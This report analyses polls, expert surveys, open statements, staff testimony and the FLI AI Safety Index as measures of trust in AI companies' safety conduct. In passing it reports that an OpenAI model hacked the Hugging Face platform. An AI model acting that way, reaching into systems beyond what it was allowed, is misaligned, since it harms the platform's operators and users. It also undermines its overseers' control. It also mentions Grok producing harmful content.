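The 89% probably overstates how firm this support is, because respondents did not have to give anything up for the regulator. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) included a trade-off and found a smaller majority. In its April survey of 2,000 UK adults, 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. The word "independent" also leaves open who appoints and pays the regulator, and some of the 89% might reconsider if it were the government.

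The campaigners' inference is therefore partly right, at least in Britain and the United States. Most people there who distrust AI companies seem to want binding rules, but many of them don't want to rely on politicians to make the rules work.

### AI companies and other industries

In autumn 2026, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share at three in five. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, but this comparison is only slightly favourable to AI firms, since both industries make money from products that harm many of their customers.

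The technology sector is a more useful comparison. The research firm GlobeScan asked nearly 32,000 people in several countries how well different sectors fulfil their responsibilities to society, according to Trellis' *AI companies face uneven public perceptions*. In GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets*, technology and computer companies rank among the top five sectors in Britain and the United States, but AI companies rank well below them.

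In Morning Consult's American figures, by contrast, AI companies score slightly higher than "large tech". The labels may explain the difference, since "large tech" probably brings Meta and Amazon to mind, while "technology and computer companies" also covers firms that make printers. The tasks also differ, and a sector's good reputation may not extend to its use of AI. In December 2025, YouGov found that no British industry had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. Technology came closest, with 28% trusting its use of AI.

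### Differences between countries

Many people use the annual *AI Index Report 2026*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), to compare countries. Its chapter on public opinion draws on surveys by other organisations, and few of the questions are about companies.

| Subject | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Will companies that use AI protect my personal data? (Ipsos, 30 countries, 2025) | 48% agree |
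| Governments | Do I trust my own government to regulate AI responsibly? (Ipsos, 30 countries, 2025) | 54% on average; US 31%, Britain 39%, Singapore 81% |
| Governments | Do I trust the EU, the US or China to regulate AI effectively? (Pew, 25 countries, 2025) | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |
| AI in general | Do products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks? (Ipsos, 30 countries, 2025) | 59% agree |
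| AI in general | Do products that use AI make me nervous? (Ipsos, 30 countries, 2025) | 52% agree |
| AI in general | Do I trust AI at work? (University of Melbourne and KPMG, employees in 47 countries, 2025) | 53% |

Only the 48% figure concerns trust in companies, and it measures trust in how any company that uses AI handles personal data. None of these figures measures trust in developers' safety stewardship, so a journalist who cites the AI Index for "global trust in AI companies" is misdescribing the data.

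The figures for governments vary enormously between countries, but it is hard to say how much of that variation is about AI. Singaporeans may trust their government with most things. Agreement bias may also be stronger in some countries than in others, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss rural or less educated people. Stanford HAI warns that Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne survey were unusually urban and well educated, which could make Nigeria look keener on AI than it is.

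Two pollsters can get quite different answers within one country. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. In Pew's survey that spring, 44% trusted it to do so effectively, about the same as the 43% who trusted the EU. If a change of pollster and wording can move the American figure by 13 points, the eight-point gap between Britain and the United States in the Ipsos survey is weak evidence that trust differs between the two countries.

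GlobeScan's rankings avoid part of this problem because people in each country compared AI companies with other sectors at home. If people in a country tend to trust everyone, they will rate every sector highly, but the order of the sectors won't change. AI companies ranked relatively high in China and Kenya and much lower in Britain and the United States, so attitudes towards these companies seem to differ between countries beyond any difference in general trust. However, "responsibilities to society" is a broad phrase, and a Kenyan respondent may have been thinking of jobs or cheap services rather than safety.

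### Can people tell the companies apart?

The CNBC and Generation Lab poll of young Americans is one of the few that compare leaders of named AI companies. It asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*), which is fairly close to asking about safety stewardship. In the table, the "trust" shares come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), and most of the "don't trust" shares come from TechRadar and Wilkins.

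| Executive | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

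Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* gives Altman's distrust as about 75%, but this must be a slip, since 31% trusted him.

Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are too close together to rank, because the margin of error for a sample of this size is about three points. Amodei trails Altman by seven points, which is probably too large a gap to be chance. Young Americans therefore seem to trust the head of Anthropic less than the head of OpenAI to act responsibly, although safety scorecards have tended to rank Anthropic above its rivals.

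A simpler explanation is that many respondents had never heard of Amodei. The two figures add up to about 100% in every row that gives both exactly, so the pollsters either offered no "don't know" option or left it out of the results. People who don't recognise his name have no reason to trust him and would naturally answer "don't trust", so that answer combines them with people who think he would act irresponsibly. In the Tech Oversight Project's January poll, 44% had no opinion even of Altman, who is probably much better known.

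An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of respondents know who Amodei is and half of those distrust him, while 95% know Zuckerberg and 70% of those distrust him. Suppose also that 92% of people choose "don't trust" for any name they don't know. The poll would then record:

Amodei: 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 92% ≈ 75%

Zuckerberg: 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 92% ≈ 71%

These totals match the published results, yet in the example Amodei is far better regarded than Zuckerberg among people who know both by name. Other assumptions would give the same totals with Amodei worse regarded, and we can't tell from the poll which are right. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, since Nadella is surely less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg and got the best score. This may be because people find Microsoft dull and familiar.

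Respondents were also probably not thinking about safety records. Altman came second in the results, which appeared in August 2026, despite the recent news, mentioned by TechSpot, that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Figures on chatbot use suggest that few Americans have much basis for comparing the companies. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 8% Musk's Grok and 6% Anthropic's Claude. People can have a view of a company without using its products, as Musk's fame shows, but name recognition is also uneven. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found that almost all Americans had heard of ChatGPT. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, only about half of respondents had heard of Claude. People who recognize a chatbot's name may still not know which company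 makes it or how that company tests its models.

The CNBC poll's age range also limits its findings. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, more than in any other age group. The CNBC poll therefore probably found more distrust than a poll of all adults would. A poll of all adults might also rank the executives differently, since older people may know different names.

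Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by surveying only people who use the products. A typical national sample of 1,000 adults would include about 60 Claude users, with a margin of error of about 13 points even before weighting. Pew's much larger sample would include about 300, with a margin of nearly six points.

A better design would first ask whether respondents had heard of each company, then ask whether they trust it, with a "don't know enough to say" option. The pollster would publish results both for all respondents and for those who had heard of the company. It would also help to include an invented executive at an invented company as a baseline. If 60% of respondents said they didn't trust the invented executive, a figure of 75% for a real but obscure one would be much less alarming.

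## How to find out what experts think of the companies

Few members of the public know enough about AI companies to compare them on safety, so it makes sense to ask experts as well. But researchers first have to decide who counts as an expert, and that decision can change the results. In a Pew survey of AI experts living in the United States, 60% of those who worked at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for private companies (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

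This gap has several possible explanations. Company researchers may have seen careful safety work that outsiders never hear about. Their pay, which often includes shares, also depends on the industry doing well, and people who distrust the industry are less likely to take a job in it. Academics have less to lose by criticising companies, but most know less about what happens inside them. Probably no group of experts is both fully informed and fully independent, so expert surveys should always show results by employer.

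Technical knowledge may also be the wrong expertise for predicting how a company will behave. A researcher who publishes on medical imaging can judge whether a claim about a model is plausible, but may know no more than an attentive newspaper reader about whether OpenAI would delay a dangerous product. A former regulator or a member of a company's safety team could know far more about that without having published a paper.

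### How Pew found its experts

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew made one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS, a leading academic meeting on machine learning, FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, found email addresses for 7,933 of them and set out to survey everyone it had an address for.

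Very few people answered Pew's first invitations, in August 2024. Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and tested whether a $25 gift card would help, using a group of 400 people. It then offered everyone the card and sent three reminders. 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

That rate is less bad than it sounds, because Pew's comparison survey of the public had a rate of only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. But Pew could correct the public sample by weighting it, because official statistics show how many Americans are young or have a degree. Nobody has such figures for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted, and McClain and colleagues warn that the results represent only the experts who responded.

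About 66% of those experts worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. About 40% were students, and a similar share were under 30, so this was not a panel of senior figures in the field.

Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, which matches the simple formula for a random sample of 1,013 people. But Pew tried to reach everyone on its list, so the main uncertainty is about the 88% who did not answer. If 45% of them lacked confidence in companies, compared with 55% of those who responded, the share for the whole list would be about 46%, which is not a majority.

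### What the experts answered

Pew asked the experts and the public the same question, on the same scale, at about the same time.

| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Experts, August–October 2024 | Public, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 3% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 13% | 6% |
| Some | 27% | 24% |
| Not too much | 39% | 39% |
| None | 16% | 20% |
| Not sure | 1% | 8% |

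If we add the "not too much" and "none" rows, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence, a gap of four points. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is nine points (56% compared with 65%), because hardly any experts were unsure. Experts were also twice as likely to choose one of the top two answers (16% compared with 8%).

The experts' doubts about companies don't seem to come from pessimism about AI in general, since 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. One expert at a private company told McClain and colleagues that companies had "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that this had much influence on what they pursued and how quickly they released it.

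It is less clear that the experts had severe risks in mind. About 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, while only 20% thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Many of the 55% may therefore have been thinking of false or biased output. The question's wording also covers every American company that uses AI, as it did in Pew's 2026 poll of the public.

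The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of employers. The 13% of respondents who worked elsewhere or had no paid job must have lacked confidence at a rate of roughly 55% for the published total to come out right. With that assumption, we can see what would happen if the university and company shares were swapped:

As surveyed: 0.66 × 60% + 0.21 × 39% + 0.13 × 55% ≈ 55%

Swapped: 0.21 × 60% + 0.66 × 39% + 0.13 × 55% ≈ 45%

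So the same opinions could have produced the headline "Most AI experts lack confidence in companies" or its opposite. Without a full list of experts, no one can tell which mix of experts is right.

The evidence for a gap between the two groups is stronger. With about 670 university staff and 210 company staff responding, a difference of 21 points is far too large to be chance. The groups differed much less over the government's ability to regulate AI, where 56% of university staff and 48% of company staff lacked confidence, so academics are not simply more distrustful of every institution.

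### Asking experts about named companies

Pew asked about American companies as a group. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked how much the researchers trusted each actor on a list to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. Trust was high for international and scientific organisations, moderate for most Western technology companies, and low for national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

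A single question about Western companies would not have shown how differently researchers saw Facebook. But the researchers answered in 2019, before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed, so the results are of little use for judging today's companies. "In the public interest" is also much broader than safety. A company could serve the public interest by making its research freely available, which some safety specialists would consider reckless.

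A new survey could keep the list of named actors but ask about one costly action, as a good poll of the public would. It should also ask respondents what they base their opinions on. Someone who has read a company's safety framework or worked with its safety staff has a different basis for judging the company than someone who has only used its chatbot.

To account for conflicts of interest, researchers could ask experts about their past and present employers, research funding and shares, and then exclude each company's staff from its rating. They would have to promise anonymity and avoid publishing results for tiny groups, because in a small field a job title and a former employer may be enough to identify someone.

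### Open statements

In an open statement, experts put their names to a judgment about a particular company, which few would do in a survey. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November 2026, illustrates what such a document can and can't establish.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the three charges that the Center for AI Safety made when it announced the statement:

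- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories endorsed a slightly different list. They accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is a different charge from weakening safety bills. An accelerationist who thinks Anthropic wants too many rules can agree with that wording, and so can a campaigner who thinks it opposed good ones. Each signature covers the whole text, so nobody can tell from the total how many people hold each view.

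The range of signatories is still informative. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in a press comment that the signatories "disagree on almost everything", so it would be hard to blame the result on one faction's bias. They include specialists such as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT.

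But many of them are eminent in other fields. The roughly 90 people listed on the statement's website on 18 November include about a dozen mathematicians, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and now runs River AI. Three signatories hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which publishes safety grades for Anthropic and its rivals.

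The number of signatures is weak evidence about expert opinion. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by the evening after the launch, and Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 five days later. Expert opinion of Anthropic is very unlikely to have become twice as harsh in those five days, so the growth mostly reflects publicity. Anyone can sign through a web form, which requires a name and email address but not a title or affiliation.

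About as many people had signed by then as had answered Pew's expert survey. Pew's 1,013 respondents could express confidence or the lack of it, whereas the signatories could only agree. Pew also knew how many people it had invited, but the signatories came from no defined group, so we can't calculate what percentage of a group signed. Someone who did not sign may think well of Anthropic, or may never have seen the statement, may have disliked one phrase in it or may have wanted to avoid offending a friend who works at the company.

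It also helps to find out who organised a statement, because the organiser usually has a large say in its wording and target. The Center for AI Safety says in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" the coalition, but acknowledges in its newsletter that it led the effort.

Individual signatories' explanations can be more useful than the total. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave his reasons a day after the launch in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic's leaders have not. Readers can check this argument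 against what the company has done, and those who reject it can say exactly where it fails.

### Testimony from staff

Employees can see things that academics and campaigners can't, such as unpublished test results and arguments over release dates. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public.

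Staff could fill the gap, but the signatories believed that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that staff had already earned.
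2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed.

Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter came shortly after news reports about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. When speaking out is this risky, other employees' silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied.

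Confidentiality agreements and self-selection distort insiders' testimony in opposite directions. The agreements keep some critics quiet, so outsiders may hear too little criticism. But people who resign in protest are more critical than the colleagues who stay, and journalists seldom report on satisfied researchers, so outsiders may also hear too much. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so counting critical employees is no better a measure of expert opinion than counting signatures.

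Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Coxon's experience makes this testimony more convincing, since few people have worked at both companies, but it is still one person's view.

Current employees then backed the account in public. According to Fortune, Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Both had something to lose by criticising their employer, which makes them more credible than a rival would be. Their openness also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because it suggests that staff can criticise the company without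 immediately losing their jobs.

Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. This is an estimate of the technology's danger, and someone could give it while trusting Anthropic more than any other developer. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

Coxon said that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and claimed that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. Even if they are, this doesn't answer the accusation, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. For the same reason, asking experts to rank the companies wouldn't show whether they think any of them is careful enough.

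Employees also sometimes sign mass statements. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed Pacing the Frontier, in which staff of AI companies called for government support for ways to deliberately slow AI development. They included 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and 267 signatories (24%) were anonymous. Someone who knew how many people each company employed could work out the share who signed.

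But the share would be a poor measure of trust. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so employees who signed were hardly defying their company, and some may have felt that their managers expected it. People can also support slowing the whole industry because they distrust their employer, or because they trust it and worry about the other companies.

### Choosing a source

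Of these sources, only a survey can estimate how common distrust is among specialists. The result should come with a description of who answered. Pew's data support the statement "55% of about 1,000 AI experts who answered a 2024 survey, most of them academics, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly," but not the broader "55% of AI experts distrust AI companies." If there is room for a second sentence, it should give the split between experts at universities and those at companies.

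Open statements are better for finding the accusations that critics are willing to defend in public. Readers can then check each accusation separately. For example, they can compare two versions of a document to see whether Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people signed the statement.

Staff testimony is often the only evidence of what happens inside a company. It deserves most weight when the witness describes specific events they know about firsthand and gains nothing by speaking, and when colleagues confirm the account. Researchers could interview less outspoken employees confidentially, but they would need legal advice on what those employees are free to disclose.

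None of these sources allows a fair ranking of companies, because the experts have seen different evidence and may be applying different standards. A fair ranking requires a panel whose members grade every company on the same indicators, using the same evidence.

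## How the FLI AI Safety Index grades companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine AI companies from the same file of evidence. The institute (FLI) publishes a new edition about twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, released in July, Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. The grades depend heavily on which topics FLI chose to include and on how it rounds scores.

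### From company list to grade

FLI started with the developers of the most capable models, using the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a website where users compare rival models' answers. It then checked which companies were still investing in frontier systems and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. FLI mostly didn't consider developers of weaker models, so Mistral's last place doesn't mean it is the least careful AI company in the world.

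FLI sorted 37 indicators into six domains. It carried over 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents, military use |
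| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

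FLI's staff gathered evidence on each company up to 3 June 2026. They relied mainly on what the companies had published, such as research papers and the "system cards" that describe a new model's capabilities and test results. They also used benchmark scores and news reports, which sometimes revealed practices that a company had not disclosed. Because of the cut-off, reviewers saw test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, but not for Fable 5, which the company released later in June.

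To fill gaps in the public record, FLI also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April. FLI counts 35 questions, although the survey's four parts add up to 34. Nearly half were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, models in internal use, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, and FLI published their responses in full, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part by ticking a box to say that nothing had changed since the previous year.

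The reviewers received all this in grading sheets, which gave each indicator's definition, the reason for including it, and FLI's findings on every company. The sheets also summarised the relevant Chinese, European and American rules, because a Chinese company may follow a government standard where an American one would publish a voluntary promise.

Four of the seven reviewers are academics who work on AI itself: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj. Robert Trager studies international governance, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven volunteered, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

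Reviewers gave each company a single letter grade for each domain, rather than grading the indicators one by one, using a scale that describes what each letter means. In Governance & Accountability, for instance, a B requires defined roles and accountability measures with only minor gaps, and an F means no credible accountability. The scale is absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

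FLI also set no fixed weights within a domain. One reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure, while another could look mainly at how it treats whistleblowers. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, a company's legal structure, one of four indicators in its domain, would make up 1/24 of its overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators would make up 1/60.

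### An indicator of conduct and an indicator of disclosure

One governance indicator, Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record, covers how companies respond when employees raise safety problems. FLI's staff looked for documented whistleblowing cases, agreements that stop people from criticising the company, signs of how its leaders treat dissent, and outside evidence on whether employees feel safe to speak up. They also looked for leaks and safety-related departures.

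The sheet defines best practice as having an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. Evidence from those 24 months should count double, to reward companies that reform.

FLI lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, so reviewers had to judge mostly from incidents. Meta had obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI had fired an executive who opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Anthropic had publicly given up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and FLI knew of no retaliation there. (Jacob Coxon's critical resignation from Anthropic came three months after the cut-off.)

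FLI found no cases, disputes or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Their employees may be content or too frightened to speak, or journalists may have little interest in them. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat this. Some saw "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation either. All three companies got an F for the domain, so the lack of reported problems can't have helped them much.

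Some of the incidents also have little to do with AI. One of Google's involves a sales employee who reported a manager for sexual boasting to clients, and a tribunal judge later dismissed her claims. Alibaba's main case is a sexual assault complaint from 2021. How a company treats these complaints is only loosely relevant to how it would treat a safety researcher, and a big old company will accumulate more complaints than a small new one.

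System Prompt Transparency, an Information Sharing indicator, is far easier to judge. A system prompt is the instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. FLI looked for the exact text, a history of past versions and an explanation of the main choices. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, although the software developer Simon Willison noticed that they omit the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI posts its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other seven companies publish none.

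Two graders would rarely disagree on this indicator, so it should be very reliable. Its validity as a measure of safety stewardship is more doubtful. xAI began publishing its prompts after two unauthorised changes to them, one of which led its chatbot, Grok, to make racially charged statements. The company did better on this indicator than Google DeepMind but got an F for Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. Outsiders can use a published prompt to check what a company told its model to do, but not whether the company would hold back a dangerous model.

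### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
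| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The table is a more reliable source for the grades than FLI's text, which has a few slips. FLI writes in one place that OpenAI got a C+ overall, and in another that no company did better than C- in Existential Safety, where the best grade was a D+.

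Three companies lead, Meta is some way behind them, and five others score below 1.0. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful. FLI says that OpenAI led in Risk Assessment, although three companies have the same letter grade in that domain. The table omits the unrounded domain scores, so readers can't tell how large the lead was.

The Current Harms domain had the most unusual ranking because it combines laboratory tests with a company's real-world record. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected and got a C-. Meta got a D-, and one reviewer cited its problems with children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict. FLI acknowledges that this domain probably understates real harm, because much of it is hard to measure or attribute to one company.

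### Reworking Anthropic's score

FLI converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

but FLI reports 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. Averaging several reviewers' grades usually gives a number between two letters, and FLI appears to round each domain down to the lower letter for display while using the full number in the overall average. A B- in the table could then stand for anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0. With all six letters at the top of their ranges, Anthropic would score almost 2.90, so 2.66 is well within the possible range.

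FLI doesn't say so, but it is fairly clear from the overall grades that it rounds scores down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it earned a C+. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and got a C. All nine overall grades fit this rule, and so do those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where 2.64 was a C+ and 0.62 an F.

Rounding down is a reasonable convention, since a student who needs 2.7 for a B- and gets 2.66 has not reached it. But rounding to the nearest letter would be just as reasonable, and it would change six of the nine grades:

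| Company | Score | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |

Only Mistral would still fail. FLI presented the failure of three companies on three continents as a main finding, but that result depends on a rounding rule that most readers won't know about.

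The choice of domains matters as much. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic's letters average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 5 = 14.0 ÷ 5 = 2.80

Because the letters are minimums, the true average is at least this high. The published 2.66 means the six unrounded scores must add up to about 15.96. A D+ accounts for between 1.3 and 1.7 of that, so the other five average roughly 2.85 to 2.93, which is a B-.

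FLI says it includes the domain because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover plans for existential risk, and prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. A grader who thinks AI beyond human control is a distant or confused worry would leave the domain out, while one who thinks it is the main danger might count little else and give Anthropic an overall grade close to its D+ in this domain. No grading method can settle that disagreement, so an overall grade always depends partly on the grader's opinion about which risks matter.

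The companies' ranking is more robust than their letter grades. Without Existential Safety, OpenAI scores about 2.4, Google DeepMind about 2.2 and Meta about 1.5, so the top four keep their places. It is therefore safer to cite Anthropic's first-place rank than its C+.

### What outsiders can't check

FLI publishes the averages but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. If three reviewers all give a domain a C+, the average is 2.3. If they give it an A, a C and a D, the average is 2.33, which is also a C+. When reviewers disagree that much, the grade mostly reflects who was on the panel rather than a shared judgment.

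Confidentiality may be useful, since a reviewer might hesitate to fail a company in public. But FLI could publish the number of reviewers in each domain and the spread of their grades without naming anyone. FLI does acknowledge an "inherent tension" between letting experts weight the indicators as they like and keeping the grades consistent.

Reviewers also graded only the domains that matched their expertise, which is sensible because a governance scholar may know little about tests for biological weapons. However, grades could differ between domains partly because different people assigned them. Existential Safety may have the lowest grades because the companies are least prepared there, because its reviewers were the strictest, or both. Comparing companies within a domain is safer, as long as the same people graded every company.

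One strict reviewer can also change a grade when the panel is small. If one of four reviewers grades a domain a full letter lower than the others, the domain score falls by 0.25, which is often enough to change its letter grade. The overall score falls by only about 0.04.

A bigger problem is that much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. FLI says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. For example, Anthropic reported in the survey that it had implemented most of its safety framework, and FLI could not look inside the company to check.

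This gives companies some reason to keep awkward facts to themselves. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use of the model, and it admitted that the tests finished only after "some period of broad internal use". FLI now recommends that OpenAI assess those risks earlier. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but they had said nothing FLI could quote. The admission can't have hurt OpenAI much, though, since FLI still ranked it first for Risk Assessment.

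The index can also miss important things that are mostly hidden from the public. FLI concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Two companies could have identical policies, but one might thank an engineer for finding a problem the night before a launch while the other launches anyway. Reviewers would learn of the difference only if someone leaked it. FLI also doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

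Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a different complaint from Mistral, which thinks the index penalises developers of open-weight models. Customers can download these models, modify them and add their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator rewards companies for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do once the model is on someone else's computer. However, FLI counts open weights in a company's favour when it assesses support for outside researchers.

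The complaint also can't explain most of Mistral's grades. A company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its models' weights. Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but it had not done so by FLI's cut-off.

### Grader and campaigner

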